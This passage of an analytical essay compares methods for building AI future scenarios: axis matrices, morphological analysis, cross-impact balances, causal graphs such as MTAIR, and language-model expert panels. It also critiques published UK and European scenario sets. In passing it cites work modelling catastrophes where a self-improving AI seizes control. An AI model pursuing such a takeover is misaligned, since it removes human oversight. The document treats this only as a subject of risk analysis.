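The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), developed in 2023, grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five axes. One axis, "ownership, access and constraints", ran from controlled to open access. The controlled end combined ownership by large technology companies, heavy computing requirements, and a limited supply of data, chips and algorithms.

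That bundle made some scenarios awkward. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge had the highest score for capability and the lowest for access. Taken literally, the two poles described AI that could improve itself in a world short of the inputs for building AI.

In the 2026 edition, the office moved constraints into the capability axis because they had "a more direct correlation" with it. The lowest level of capability is now a world in which constraints slow progress. This small merger puts a cause on the same axis as its effect. The other axis became distribution and model access, but it still ties the number of leading developers to the openness of their models.

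The office also split one axis in two, a change in the opposite direction. In 2023 the axis for the use of AI had included effects on jobs. In 2026 the office made labour displacement a separate, sixth axis to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to employment. That doubled the possible combinations of extremes from 32 to 64.

Adoption and displacement are presumably dependent, since AI that few firms use can't replace many workers. But high adoption doesn't always bring high displacement, and the difference matters to a government. In Augmented Growth, a scenario the office added in 2026, adoption is fairly high, but humans stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. A single axis for both would have made that future hard to represent. The office apparently saw less to gain from separating constraints and capability.

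The new axes still fall short of the glossary's standard. In its own notes, the office links higher capability with narrower access, weaker security and less global cooperation. It also generally assumes that higher capability leads to more adoption, but accepts that legal or cultural barriers could prevent this.

When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it treated high capability as given and varied the other factors, because its main question was how the health system would deploy advanced AI. Holding capability roughly constant weakens any dependence between the other factors that arises because capability affects them both. It also means the department has no scenario in which AI progress is slow.

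### Importance against tidiness

The most serious objection to the requirement is that, applied strictly, it would tend to exclude coupled uncertainties, which may be the ones that matter most. These include the drivers with cascading effects that UNDP tells teams to look for.

Suppose the department replaces the concentration axis with one unrelated to pace, such as whether people mostly speak or type to AI systems. All four cells now have a probability of 0.25, and the effective number of cells rises from 3.6 to 4. But the department would probably adopt the same policies whether people speak or type. For its decisions, the matrix has only two distinct cells, fast and slow, so the change has removed a cell that was merely unlikely but made two others redundant.

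A team can also be wrong about what is implausible. Wright and colleagues treat the causal links a team draws as the team's own constructions. They recommend bringing in outsiders, whose knowledge may show that a seemingly settled matter is still uncertain. A team that merges its axes before hearing from them may rule out a future it needed to consider.

The unlikely cell may be the one a government wants. The Government Office for Science leaves new UK policy out of its scenarios so that departments can use them to test their own ideas. If fast progress leads to concentration only when governments do nothing, competition policy might need to aim for fast progress without concentration, and merging the axes would remove that outcome from the discussion.

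Defenders of the requirement have a good reply to the first of these points. Under Wright and Cairns's rule, Factor C comes from the same chart as A and B, and Wright and colleagues look for it among the factors with high impact and low predictability, so speaking or typing would not qualify. Merging keeps both original factors in the stories, so the four cells cover three important uncertainties. Roth and colleagues complain that Factor C is only a "Plan B" with no regular place in the design, but a team that merges its first two factors gives it one.

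That reply is strongest when fast progress and concentration nearly always come together, because merging the two axes then loses little and makes room for another. With the experts' figures, merging would discard futures with a combined probability of 0.30, including the closed shop at 0.20, to avoid one cell at 0.10. The department would do better to require only that all four cells be plausible, and to use independence to choose between pairs of axes that matter about equally.

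## The view that many factors should be kept and inconsistent pairs removed

A team that merges two axes can lose a viable scenario, such as the closed shop, because a two-by-two matrix has room for only two factors. In morphological analysis, a team lists as many factors as it thinks matter, works out every combination of their outcomes, and deletes the combinations that contain two incompatible outcomes. The factors may depend on each other, because the team deals with dependence by deleting combinations instead of factors.

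Suppose the department adds public acceptance of AI to pace and concentration. Three factors with two outcomes each make eight combinations. If the department decides that fast progress can't happen in a dispersed field, it deletes both versions of the crowded sprint, one with public acceptance and one with public resistance. Six combinations remain, including two versions of the closed shop.

### Why teams check pairs

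The full list of combinations is called the grid, and the check for incompatible outcomes is called a cross-consistency assessment. The team takes two factors at a time and checks whether each pair of outcomes could occur in the same future. If a pair could not, the team removes every combination that contains it.

Teams check pairs because there are far fewer of them. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, which is too many for a workshop to discuss one by one. But they form only 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs of factors. Each has four pairs of outcomes, so the team makes 144 judgements, each about two things at a time. The gap widens quickly as the grid grows:

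| Factors | Combinations | Pairs of factors | Pairs of outcomes to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with two outcomes | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 with two outcomes | 32 | 10 | 40 |
| 9 with two outcomes | 512 | 36 | 144 |
| 10 with four outcomes | 1,048,576 | 45 | 720 |
| 15 with four outcomes | 1,073,741,824 | 105 | 1,680 |

Someone has to judge whether each pair of outcomes is consistent, which limits how many factors can be kept. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, put the practical maximum at 10 to 15 factors when each has four outcomes.

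Ruling out one pair of values as inconsistent removes a quarter of all combinations in a grid of yes-or-no factors, however many factors there are. With nine factors, that is 128 futures. If the judgement was wrong, the team has discarded them without examining any.

### From 32 combinations to five in the UK scenarios

The Government Office for Science used morphological analysis for its 2023 scenarios. Five axes, each with two extremes, gave 32 combinations. The office cut these to 13, and experts then voted for the final five.

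Experts consulted by the UK government also used the workshops to judge which outcomes belong together. High capability, in their view, fitted best with controlled access, less safe systems and low global cooperation. They reasoned that the most capable systems would probably need so much data and computing power that large firms would control them. They thought low capability fitted best with open access, because open-source developers would catch up if progress at the big laboratories slowed.

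The final scenarios often go against these judgements. Unpredictable Advanced AI has the top score of 5 for both capability and access, while AI Disappoints has the bottom score of 1 for both. Of the three scenarios at either end of the capability scale, only Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge has the level of access the experts expected, but its systems are fairly safe, which they did not expect.

The office was probably right not to delete combinations on the basis of these judgements. Saying that high capability fits best with controlled access means that controlled access is more likely than open access, which may still be possible. A strict filter would have removed the only scenario in which anyone can obtain the most capable models. That scenario supports one of the office's main findings, that regulation may have to cover every developer and user of an open system as well as its creators.

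The office also made the scenarios more moderate than the 32 combinations it started from. Of the scenarios' 25 scores, 12 lie between the extremes, and AI 'Wild West' has only one extreme score.

### A survey of separate outcomes

Morphological analysis usually relies on a small group of experts in one room. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) used a survey instead, because experts disagree widely about advanced AI. The survey collected 79 responses on how likely each outcome was and 42 on how much it would affect security and stability. Respondents included AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums on AI alignment.

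The call for participants, *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk*, described 13 factors with 43 outcomes. The published study has 14 factors and reports 47 outcomes, though its results list 46. Four factors have four outcomes and ten have three, which makes 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations.

Kilian and colleagues did not work through these combinations. They formed pairs of outcomes, gave each pair the average of its two outcomes' scores, and ran a clustering algorithm that groups pairs with similar scores. This sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups, from which they developed four scenarios:

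- Balancing Act has slow progress and widely available AI in a world of isolated countries.
- Accelerating Change has competing blocs and powerful technology companies, with progress faster than institutions can manage.
- Shadow Intelligent Networks has many modest AI systems that become powerful by interacting.
- Emergence has a sudden jump in capability inside one secretive programme during an arms race.

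Averaging the likelihoods of two outcomes can't show whether one depends on the other. Respondents gave a 45% likelihood to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or less. They gave 38% to one laboratory or government programme having advanced AI to itself, and 66% to several leading companies in different countries having it. The average is therefore about 56% for a fast takeoff with several companies and about 42% for a fast takeoff with one developer. But two outcomes can't be likelier together than the less likely one is alone, so the probability of a fast takeoff with several companies is at most 45%. Several companies will also have a higher average than one developer at any pace of takeoff, because respondents rated that outcome higher on its own.

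The three periods in which advanced AI might arrive scored 42%, 66% and 43%, which add up to 151%, so the scores are not really probabilities. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each outcome separately and presented the survey as a ranking exercise, not a forecast. The scores are therefore reasonable for ranking single outcomes, but they don't measure which outcomes are compatible.

The study looked for links by correlating the ratings and found two clusters, one leaning towards fast takeoff and centralised control, the other towards slower takeoff and wider distribution. The department's experts expected much the same pattern. However, people can score two outcomes alike without thinking that one makes the other more likely, so the clusters are weak evidence that fast progress would centralise control.

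### Four rules applied to 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations published enough detail for others to rework its reduction. It chose morphological analysis because the method can handle more than two axes, and cited its use in Norwegian security planning. It treated each of the nine factors that remained after its earlier filter as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations. It then looked at pairs and triplets of outcomes and listed four kinds of combination to discard. The table uses the Centre's codes for these.

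| Combination removed | Removed by this rule alone | Left after applying the rules in order |
|---|---|---|
| No method for aligning highly capable AI, and no automated AI research | 128 | 384 |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China, and no international safety agreement | 64 | 336 |
| Powerful open-weight models, and inadequate guardrails against misuse | 128 | 252 |
| An escalating US–China race, and no automated AI research | 128 | 210 |

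The rules leave 7 of the 8 combinations of front-runner, US lead and agreement, and 3 of the 4 combinations of open weights and guardrails. They leave 5 of the 8 combinations of automated research, alignment and rivalry. No rule involves the ninth factor, whether AI agents can reliably do ordinary office tasks, so both its outcomes remain. That leaves 7 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 210 combinations in total.

The alignment rule removes futures for being less useful. The centre argued that alignment is less critical if AI never automates its own research, because the systems are less likely to become highly capable. That is a reason to treat "aligned" and "not aligned" as one case in such futures. The rule instead deletes "not aligned" and keeps the odder case, so in every remaining future without automated research, somebody has found a way to align systems too capable for humans to assess. The centre could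 have avoided this by leaving alignment blank wherever research isn't automated, which would still have left 210 combinations.

**The front-runner rule** is the only one that rests on definitions. A front-runner is at least a year ahead of everyone, so an American front-runner can't have a narrow lead over China, but a front-runner from another country is compatible with a narrow American lead. If a Chinese developer were two years ahead, for example, the leading American developer would have no lead, which counts as a narrow lead under the definition. As written, the rule deletes every future in which China has a clear lead and no international agreement exists. The centre justified the rule by pointing to the companies that lead AI development today, but it is a strong assumption that they will stay ahead.

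The explanation of this rule also contradicts the centre's table of definitions. It describes a narrow lead as the US being *at least* one year ahead, but the table says *less than* one year. Under the explanation's wording, an American front-runner would guarantee the outcome that the rule is meant to exclude. The table must be right, since a lead of more than a year is hardly narrow.

The centre based its open-weights rule on usefulness. It wanted to exclude futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, and said this was "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. However, the code it gave removes open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, which are roughly the futures it wanted to keep.

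Correcting the code would leave the total at 210 but change a third of the remaining combinations. It would replace the 70 that have open weights and adequate guardrails with 70 that have open weights and inadequate guardrails, as the text describes. The finished scenarios seem to follow the text, since one of them, Decentralised Mayhem, features AI-driven cyberattacks that developers try to counter with closed models. Neither version quite matches the centre's aim, because the centre defined the guardrails factor by the safeguards on closed models and biological design tools, not on open-weight models.

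The arms-race rule rests on the centre's judgement that governments would be unlikely to make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research brings. But the centre's definition of an escalating race requires only that both governments have launched big projects, for example with investments above $10 billion, in pursuit of a decisive advantage. Governments could do that because they expect automated research, or fear that a rival will get it first. In the centre's Arms Race scenario, a state-backed training run in 2027 produces a leap in automation, so state involvement comes before at least some of the gains.

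This rule also exposes a weakness of yes-or-no factors, which record whether something has happened but not when. A race without automated research may be unlikely as a final outcome but still likely as an earlier stage.

A fifth rule would arguably have been better justified than any of these four. It would exclude scenarios in which AI agents can triple the speed of the entire AI research process but can't reliably carry out ordinary office tasks of more than five steps. An AI system specialised in research might fit that description, but the combination is strange. It appears in 84 of the 210 remaining scenarios, so excluding it would leave 126.

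### From 210 combinations to five scenarios

The four rules cut the number of combinations by a factor of about 2.4, to 210. The Centre for Future Generations then grouped these into about ten narratives, a further reduction by a factor of about 21. Its staff began with world states they considered essential, such as escalating competition between the United States and China. They described a typical version, with automated research, a narrow American lead and no treaty, and then asked whether changing the other factors would affect decisions.

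That typical version, which includes an escalating race, fits 12 of the 210 combinations. The 12 differ in whether agents can do office work, whether alignment is solved, and the state of open weights and guardrails. The centre merged combinations into other scenarios when it thought such differences didn't change the basic story.

After feedback from outside experts and further revision, the ten or so narratives became five scenarios with alternative endings: the Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The centre acknowledged that grouping had removed some nuanced variations, and that others might judge plausibility and relevance differently. It aimed for no more than ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming readers.

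Grouping is a sensible way to deal with redundant combinations, and no set of consistency rules could have produced five scenarios from nine loosely linked factors. But the final set therefore depends much more on what the centre considered relevant to policy than on what it considered possible. A future missing from the five scenarios may still have passed the consistency check. The centre grouped most of the missing combinations that passed the check with others, and it did not publish a list of which went where.

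### Choosing consistent and dissimilar scenarios

Seeve and Vilkkumaa offer a more systematic way to make the final choice. Experts score each pair of outcomes from −3 (strongly inconsistent) to 3 (strongly consistent). A combination's score is the average of its pairs' scores.

One example is an electricity company in Finland. A traditional market, few customers switching supplier and gradual digitalisation are all consistent with one another, so each of the three pairs scores 3 and the combination averages 3. If newcomers from other industries enter the market while few customers switch and digitalisation remains gradual, the two pairs involving the newcomers score −3 and the third still scores 3, for an average of −1.

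A computer then keeps the most consistent combinations, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 of them, and searches for the smallest set in which every outcome of every factor appears at least once. If several sets are equally small, it picks the one whose least consistent member has the highest score. In the electricity example, it picks four scenarios that each score 2.33 over four that average 2.42 but include two that score 2.

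Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which plans for disruptions to essential supplies, used this approach in 2017. Ten factors with four outcomes each gave about a million combinations, and a computer kept the 10,000 most consistent. Four scenarios could have covered every outcome, but the organisation wanted five, including some with outcomes that were not necessarily in the most consistent combinations. The project group therefore chose the final scenarios by hand, using a map that placed similar combinations close together. The map captured only about 31% of the variation among combinations, so two scenarios could look more similar than they were. People also made the final selection for the British and European sets, but the Finnish group could see how consistent each candidate was.

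Averaging can hide a contradiction. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and if 44 score 2 and one scores −3, the average is still 1.89. Seeve and Vilkkumaa accept this because deleting a combination for one bad pair can discard interesting futures. They also describe a scale on which the lowest score is minus infinity, so one such pair rules out the whole combination. A team could keep that score for true contradictions, such as an American front-runner with a narrow American lead, and use ordinary negative scores for pairs that are merely awkward.

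Covering every outcome is also a weak test of variety when each factor has only two outcomes. In the department's matrix, the runaway leader and the common tool together cover fast and slow progress and concentrated and dispersed fields. The method would stop at these two scenarios, which are the same two the department would get by merging its axes. Two opposite combinations could likewise cover all 18 outcomes of the centre's nine factors. A team with yes-or-no factors would need to add its own requirements, for instance that the set include a scenario with slow progress and a concentrated field.

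### Contradictions among three outcomes

A set of outcomes can be impossible even when every pair in it is possible. Suppose three of the factors are whether the United States, China and Europe each have at least 40% of the world's AI computing power. Any two could reach 40%, but all three together would need 120%. Checking only pairs would therefore fail to remove this combination.

Checking triplets is possible but laborious. Nine yes-or-no factors have 84 triplets with eight combinations each, which adds 672 judgements to the 144 for pairs. Seeve and Vilkkumaa calculate that checking triplets in the Finnish case would have taken 7,680 judgements instead of 720. They suggest checking triplets only for selected factors. For three factors with four outcomes each, the number of judgements rises only from 48 to 64.

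The centre's front-runner rule similarly allowed a front-runner to coexist with a narrow American lead if there was an international agreement, presumably because the front-runner might then be a multilateral project. A pairwise check would have had to keep or delete all 128 combinations with a front-runner and a narrow lead, whereas the triplet removed only 64.

Missed triplets are therefore manageable. A team that ends up with five scenarios can read each one as a whole and notice if the shares of computing power add up to more than 100%. Most unnoticed contradictions are in combinations that nobody selects, where they do little harm beyond inflating the count of surviving combinations.

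### Possible but unlikely pairs

A more serious problem is that the check treats all surviving combinations alike. Of the centre's 210 surviving combinations, 168 include automated AI research and 42 do not, because two of the four rules delete only combinations without it. One of those two rules concerns relevance, not plausibility. The imbalance is therefore not evidence of whether AI will automate its own research, and treating the surviving combinations as equally likely would give automated research an unjustified 80% chance.

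Consistency scores do not solve this, because outcomes can fit together and still be improbable. A ten-year halt in chip production would fit very well with a standstill in AI progress, but neither is likely. Seeve and Vilkkumaa accept that planners need to judge the relative likelihood of scenarios if they are to use them for strategic choices. They suggest combining likelihood estimates for individual outcomes with consistency scores interpreted as statements of probability, but leave the theory for this to future research.

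This does not solve the department's original problem with the crowded sprint. The department's experts gave it a probability of 0.10, so it is not a contradiction, but it is less likely than the runaway leader, at 0.40. Deleting the pair would treat a one-in-ten chance as zero, while keeping it would list the crowded sprint alongside the runaway leader with no sign that the runaway leader is four times as likely.

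## The view that influences should be scored and the scenarios computed

In cross-impact analysis, experts score how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders the others, and a computer uses the scores to work out which combinations of outcomes are consistent. The department's experts could then record that fast progress favours a concentrated field without having to rule out the crowded sprint.

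In *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009), Weimer-Jehle credits Gordon and Hayward with introducing cross-impact analysis in 1968. Analysts collected expert judgements in a matrix and used it to calculate how the whole system would probably behave. Critics objected that such judgements were too weak a basis for complicated calculations. Weimer-Jehle developed a simpler version, cross-impact balances, in 2001 and described it in detail in 2006. It needs only addition and comparison, and researchers have used it mainly for energy, innovation and climate scenarios.

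The technique has received only mild support in AI. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from other industries and rated cross-impact analysis "encouraged", the mildest of their three ratings. They cite the survey by Kilian and colleagues as an application to AI, although no one in that survey scored how one outcome would influence another.

### How the balances work

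A cross-impact balance takes four steps:

1. The team lists its factors and gives each one two or more outcomes.
2. Experts score the direct influence of each outcome on each outcome of every other factor, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). They score the two directions separately, because fast progress may affect concentration more than concentration affects progress.
3. For a given combination, a computer adds up the scores that each possible outcome receives from the outcomes chosen for the other factors.
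4. It keeps the combination if every chosen outcome scores at least as well as its rivals. A tie is enough.

In symbols, let C_ij(a, b) be the influence of outcome a of factor i on outcome b of factor j. A combination z is consistent if

Σ_i C_ij(z_i, z_j) ≥ Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l)

for every factor j and every possible outcome l of that factor.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five people who form opinions under one another's influence. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Only two are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree.

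Neither Tom nor Ray directly influences the other, but they hold the same opinion in both cases, partly because Helen influences them both. The calculation can therefore reveal dependence that no expert scored directly, including dependence from a common cause.

### Pace, concentration and openness

Suppose the department adds a third factor, openness, meaning how freely others can obtain and run capable models. Its poles are "closed" and "open". The department treats pace as external, so no other factor in the matrix influences it, and both fast and slow progress always pass the test.

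Each of the other factors has two outcomes, so a single number can describe each influence. The invented scores below are positive for influences that favour a concentrated field or closed models, and negative for those that favour a dispersed field or open models.

| Source of influence | Support for "concentrated" over "dispersed" | Support for "closed" over "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | +2 | +1 |
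| Slow progress | −1 | −1 |
| Closed models | +1 | |
| Open models | −2 | |
| Concentrated field | | +2 |
| Dispersed field | | −1 |

There are eight combinations to test:

| Combination | Support for "concentrated" | Support for "closed" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, concentrated, closed | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Kept |
| Fast, concentrated, open | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Rejected: models would close |
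| Fast, dispersed, closed | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Rejected: the field would concentrate |
| Fast, dispersed, open | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Kept on two ties |
| Slow, concentrated, closed | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 + 2 = 1 | Kept on one tie |
| Slow, concentrated, open | −1 − 2 = −3 | −1 + 2 = 1 | Rejected: both would change |
| Slow, dispersed, closed | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Rejected: models would open |
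| Slow, dispersed, open | −1 − 2 = −3 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Kept |

Four combinations remain. In all of them, a concentrated field goes with closed models and a dispersed field with open ones. Openness is therefore redundant, since crossing pace with openness would give the same four futures as crossing pace with concentration. A pairwise consistency check might have kept all eight combinations, because a concentrated field can have open models without contradiction.

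All four cells of the department's original matrix survive, but the crowded sprint and the closed shop survive only because of ties. If the experts raised the influence of fast progress on concentration from +2 to +3, the crowded sprint would have a total of +1 in favour of concentration and would drop out. That would leave the same three cells as a strict rule that fast progress requires concentration.

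The crowded sprint therefore depends on fast progress favouring concentration no more strongly than open models favour dispersal, and favouring closed models no more strongly than a dispersed field favours open ones. Determining whether either condition holds in the real AI industry requires evidence beyond the calculation.

### From scores to probabilities

Cross-impact balances can also show how many starting combinations lead to each scenario, but these counts are not probabilities, though they resemble them. The computer starts from a combination, replaces each losing outcome with the winning one and repeats until nothing changes. If ties leave an outcome as it is, three of the eight combinations in the example end in the runaway leader and three in the common tool. The crowded sprint and the closed shop are each reached only from themselves.

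Dividing by eight gives 0.375 for the runaway leader and the common tool and 0.125 for the other two. These figures only count starting points, though they look plausible next to the experts' 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20. Weimer-Jehle shows that changing the rule for updating the outcomes can change these counts but never changes which combinations are consistent.

Other cross-impact methods do calculate probabilities. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) describes some that reconcile inconsistent expert judgements into one probability distribution over all scenarios.

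Another option is a causal graph, in which arrows connect each factor to those it affects and experts estimate the probability of each outcome given its causes. The earlier example, in which larger training runs either keep producing gains or stop doing so, is a small causal graph. Graphs can require many estimates. A yes-or-no factor with seven yes-or-no causes needs 2⁷ = 128 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Scoring each cause separately takes only 14 numbers, but it assumes that the influences add up.

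### The MTAIR graph of takeoff and distribution

Researchers have drawn several graphs of AI risk. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) combined fault trees, which work back from a bad outcome to the events that could produce it, with diagrams of possible interventions. It focused on catastrophes in which a self-improving AI seizes control.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, covered more of the debate. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk in a graph that builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. One part of the graph, described in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, connects versions of the department's two axes.

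Takeoff speed is how fast the world economy grows once machines can do almost all economically relevant information work. AI in that period is "distributed" if many systems have comparable power, rather than one or a few dominating. The distribution question excludes a deliberate national or international effort that concentrates most of the world's research, which the project treats separately.

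Takeoff speed depends mainly on whether AI improves itself in an accelerating loop, called an intelligence explosion. If it does, growth keeps speeding up until it reaches physical limits. If it doesn't, the model estimates a new, steady growth rate from the agricultural and industrial revolutions, then adjusts that rate for how hard AI is to improve and how far above human level AI can go.

Some influences on distribution do not depend on takeoff speed. A sudden jump in capability favours whichever project makes it first. High fixed costs shut out competitors, and large gains from extra hardware let leaders reinvest their profits and pull further ahead. Distribution is more likely if AI systems can easily trade knowledge and improvements to their code.

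Takeoff speed affects distribution indirectly. Followers find it harder to catch up by imitation when the leader is moving quickly. Fast growth also makes it more likely that a leader gains more by using its discoveries than by selling them, in which case it may keep them secret. But there is no direct arrow from speed to distribution, because every competitor could accelerate equally and leave nobody ahead. The project concludes that a faster takeoff makes distributed AI less likely, though "by a highly uncertain amount".

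The two outcomes also have a common cause. If AI is easy to improve at around human level, takeoff is likely to be faster, and leaders are likely to gain more from extra hardware, which makes distribution less likely.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* also summarises the public positions of the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, and a generic sceptic:

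| | Intelligence explosion | Sudden jump | Growth after takeoff | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Keeps accelerating, with no significant intermediate doublings | No |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Keeps accelerating, after doublings that take about a year | Yes |
| Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks or months | Yes |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles over years or longer | Yes |

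The first three all expect growth that is extremely fast by today's standards, but only Yudkowsky expects concentration. Christiano and Hanson both describe something like a crowded sprint. None of the four expects slow growth with concentrated AI, so a matrix built from their views would lack the closed shop, whereas the department was worried about losing the crowded sprint.

The project specified the direction of influences much more clearly than their size. It had not settled how to define or count the breakthroughs still needed, and it gave one important question about hardware a fixed likelihood for each type of AI. It planned to express the growth rate as a broad probability distribution because the uncertainty spanned several orders of magnitude. The summary report describes initial software that can accept probability estimates, but the software does not establish how strongly speed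 affects distribution. For the department, the crowded sprint has a probability of 0.10 or close to zero, depending on the strength of that effect.

The MTAIR graph also has no loops. In the worked example, concentration and closed models reinforce each other, and a graph without loops can represent this only by using separate variables for different dates, for instance with an arrow from closed models in 2027 to concentration in 2028. Cross-impact balances can include such feedback directly.

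### A panel of simulated experts

The number of scores grows quickly with the number of factors. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used 15 factors with three outcomes each to study Germany's energy transition up to 2050, which required 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores. Human experts taking a minute per score would have needed more than 31 hours.

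Ross and Ross had a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. They instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required a consensus on every item. The simulated experts chose the factors, defined the outcomes and gave each influence a score and a confidence level from 1 to 5.

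A computer then simulated 10,000 pathways in five-year steps. For each pathway, it drew new scores around the agreed values, with a wider spread where confidence was low, and added random shocks. The share of pathways aligned with net-zero emissions grew towards 2050. The language model then played ten stakeholders, who chose one pathway from four candidates. Finally, it played three modelling experts, who turned the chosen pathway into numbers such as carbon prices.

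The chosen pathway reaches net-zero-aligned emissions with a limited role for hydrogen and a late tightening of climate policy, in 2045. The emissions result is weak evidence about Germany, because the stakeholders were instructed to prefer pathways that reach net zero. The policy tightening came from a random transition, not from the scored influences.

Ross and Ross kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so others can trace each score to an argument, which is rare in scenario work. They also estimate that the process takes days instead of months. But they report no comparison with human experts. One model played all five roles, so the opinions are not independent and may share the same mistakes. Ross and Ross suggest using different models as the experts, which would reduce this problem but probably not remove it, since models learn from much of the same text.

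A simulated panel could give the department a cheap first draft of the matrix. Human experts could then spend their time on the few scores that determine whether a cell is kept.

### Shocks that move the system

A temporary shock can move the world from one consistent combination to another. Suppose the influence of fast progress on concentration is +3, and the world starts as the common tool, with slow progress, a dispersed field and open models. Progress then speeds up for a few years:

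1. Support for concentration becomes 3 − 2 = +1, so the field concentrates.
2. Support for closed models becomes 1 + 2 = +3, so developers close their models.
3. Progress slows again. Support for concentration falls to −1 + 1 = 0, which is not enough to disperse the field, and support for closed models is still +1.

The world ends up as the closed shop. Progress is slow at the beginning and the end, but the burst in between has left the field concentrated. A matrix that records only the pace in 2030 would not show this history.

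Ross tested several kinds of disturbance on the simulated panel's energy matrix, with 500 runs of each type:

| Type of run | What Ross varied |
|---|---|
| One large shock | A stronger disturbance in 2030 |
| Alternative worlds | Three versions of the influences, each with its own size of shock |
| Uncertain influences | New scores in every period, with a spread that grew over time |
| Background shocks | Ordinary random disturbances only |

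In the runs with uncertain influences, 14 of 500 pathways (2.8%) ended with high emissions. In the other types of run, none or almost none did. An analyst who relied on a single matrix could therefore have missed this outcome.

The 2.8% figure is not the probability of high emissions in Germany. The spread of the scores doubled in the second period and tripled in the third, on a scale of only −3 to +3, so some of these pathways may come from scores that no expert would defend. Ross warns that the types of run differ in several ways at once, so differences between their results do not measure the effect of any one change. He describes the method as "structured expert judgement stepped through time", not a validated model of how economies adjust.

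In the runs with one large shock, an average of 43% of periods ended in an inconsistent combination, partly because Ross limited how many changes could happen within a period, so the system often ran out of time to settle. Real institutions can also run out of time. If the department cares about a particular date, such as 2030, the world may be between two consistent combinations then, and a list of consistent combinations would leave that future out.

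### Stories the present can reach

Cross-impact balances identify consistent combinations of outcomes but do not explain how the world would reach them. Polyscene, the planning software by Abdelwahed and colleagues, starts from the present and searches for sequences of events. The analyst lists the possible events, what each one requires and changes, and what each actor wants. Polyscene returns one story for each combination of final outcomes that it can reach within a set number of events, so two stories with the same ending count as one scenario. It does not rank scenarios by likelihood.

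Abdelwahed and colleagues tested it on possible wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from 1 January 2021. The six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of war and peace. With at most five events, the software found eight combinations that included a war. Five pairs went to war in at least one story. Three of those pairs had gone to war by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs, Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States, had not.

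A random pick of five of the 15 pairs would include all three real wars about once in 45 tries. But seven pairs were already classed as tense or hostile in the software's starting data, and all three wars came from those seven. A random pick of five of the seven would include all three two times in seven. The researchers also chose the countries after the wars had happened, so the test is encouraging but not strong evidence of foresight.

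They ran a similar test on shipping disruptions. For the Suez Canal, the software found the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023, but in its story the cause was a blocked canal, not attacks on ships. It missed the factory stoppages in Europe that followed in January 2024. Its stories were limited to five events, too few to run down a manufacturer's stock of parts, and raising the limit to seven added no new outcomes.

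None of the tests involved AI. To build an AI case, the department would have to list events such as a leak of model weights or a merger between developers, and the stories could include only those events. The department could then find out whether the crowded sprint is reachable from today's conditions by 2030, even if it would not last.

### Whose scores?

The original complaint about cross-impact analysis, that its inputs are subjective, still applies to the balances. Experts may disagree about an influence because they have different theories of how AI will develop. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes such a dispute over how closely growth in AI capabilities will be tied to changes in the economy. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally expect a close link, while those who expect a rapid takeoff argue that one could change without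 the other.

Averaging hides this kind of disagreement. Suppose one expert scores the influence of fast progress on concentration at +1 and another at +3. The crowded sprint could last according to the first expert's matrix but not the second's. Averaging the scores to +2 keeps the crowded sprint on a tie. The department should calculate the scenarios separately for each expert and compare the lists.

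Subjective scores still have an advantage over a workshop vote on which cells feel plausible. If someone disputes the result, the group can find the score that led to it and argue about that influence.

### Influences that depend on a third factor

Experts score one influence at a time, but adding the scores can still represent some effects that need two causes together. Suppose a field stays concentrated only if models are closed and advanced chips are scarce. If each condition adds 1 to the score for concentration when present and subtracts 2 when absent, the total is positive only when both are present.

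Adding influence scores fails when a third factor can reverse an influence, because one score cannot represent opposite effects. For example, fast progress might concentrate the field if models are closed, because the leader keeps its gains, but disperse it if models are open, because followers can copy each advance.

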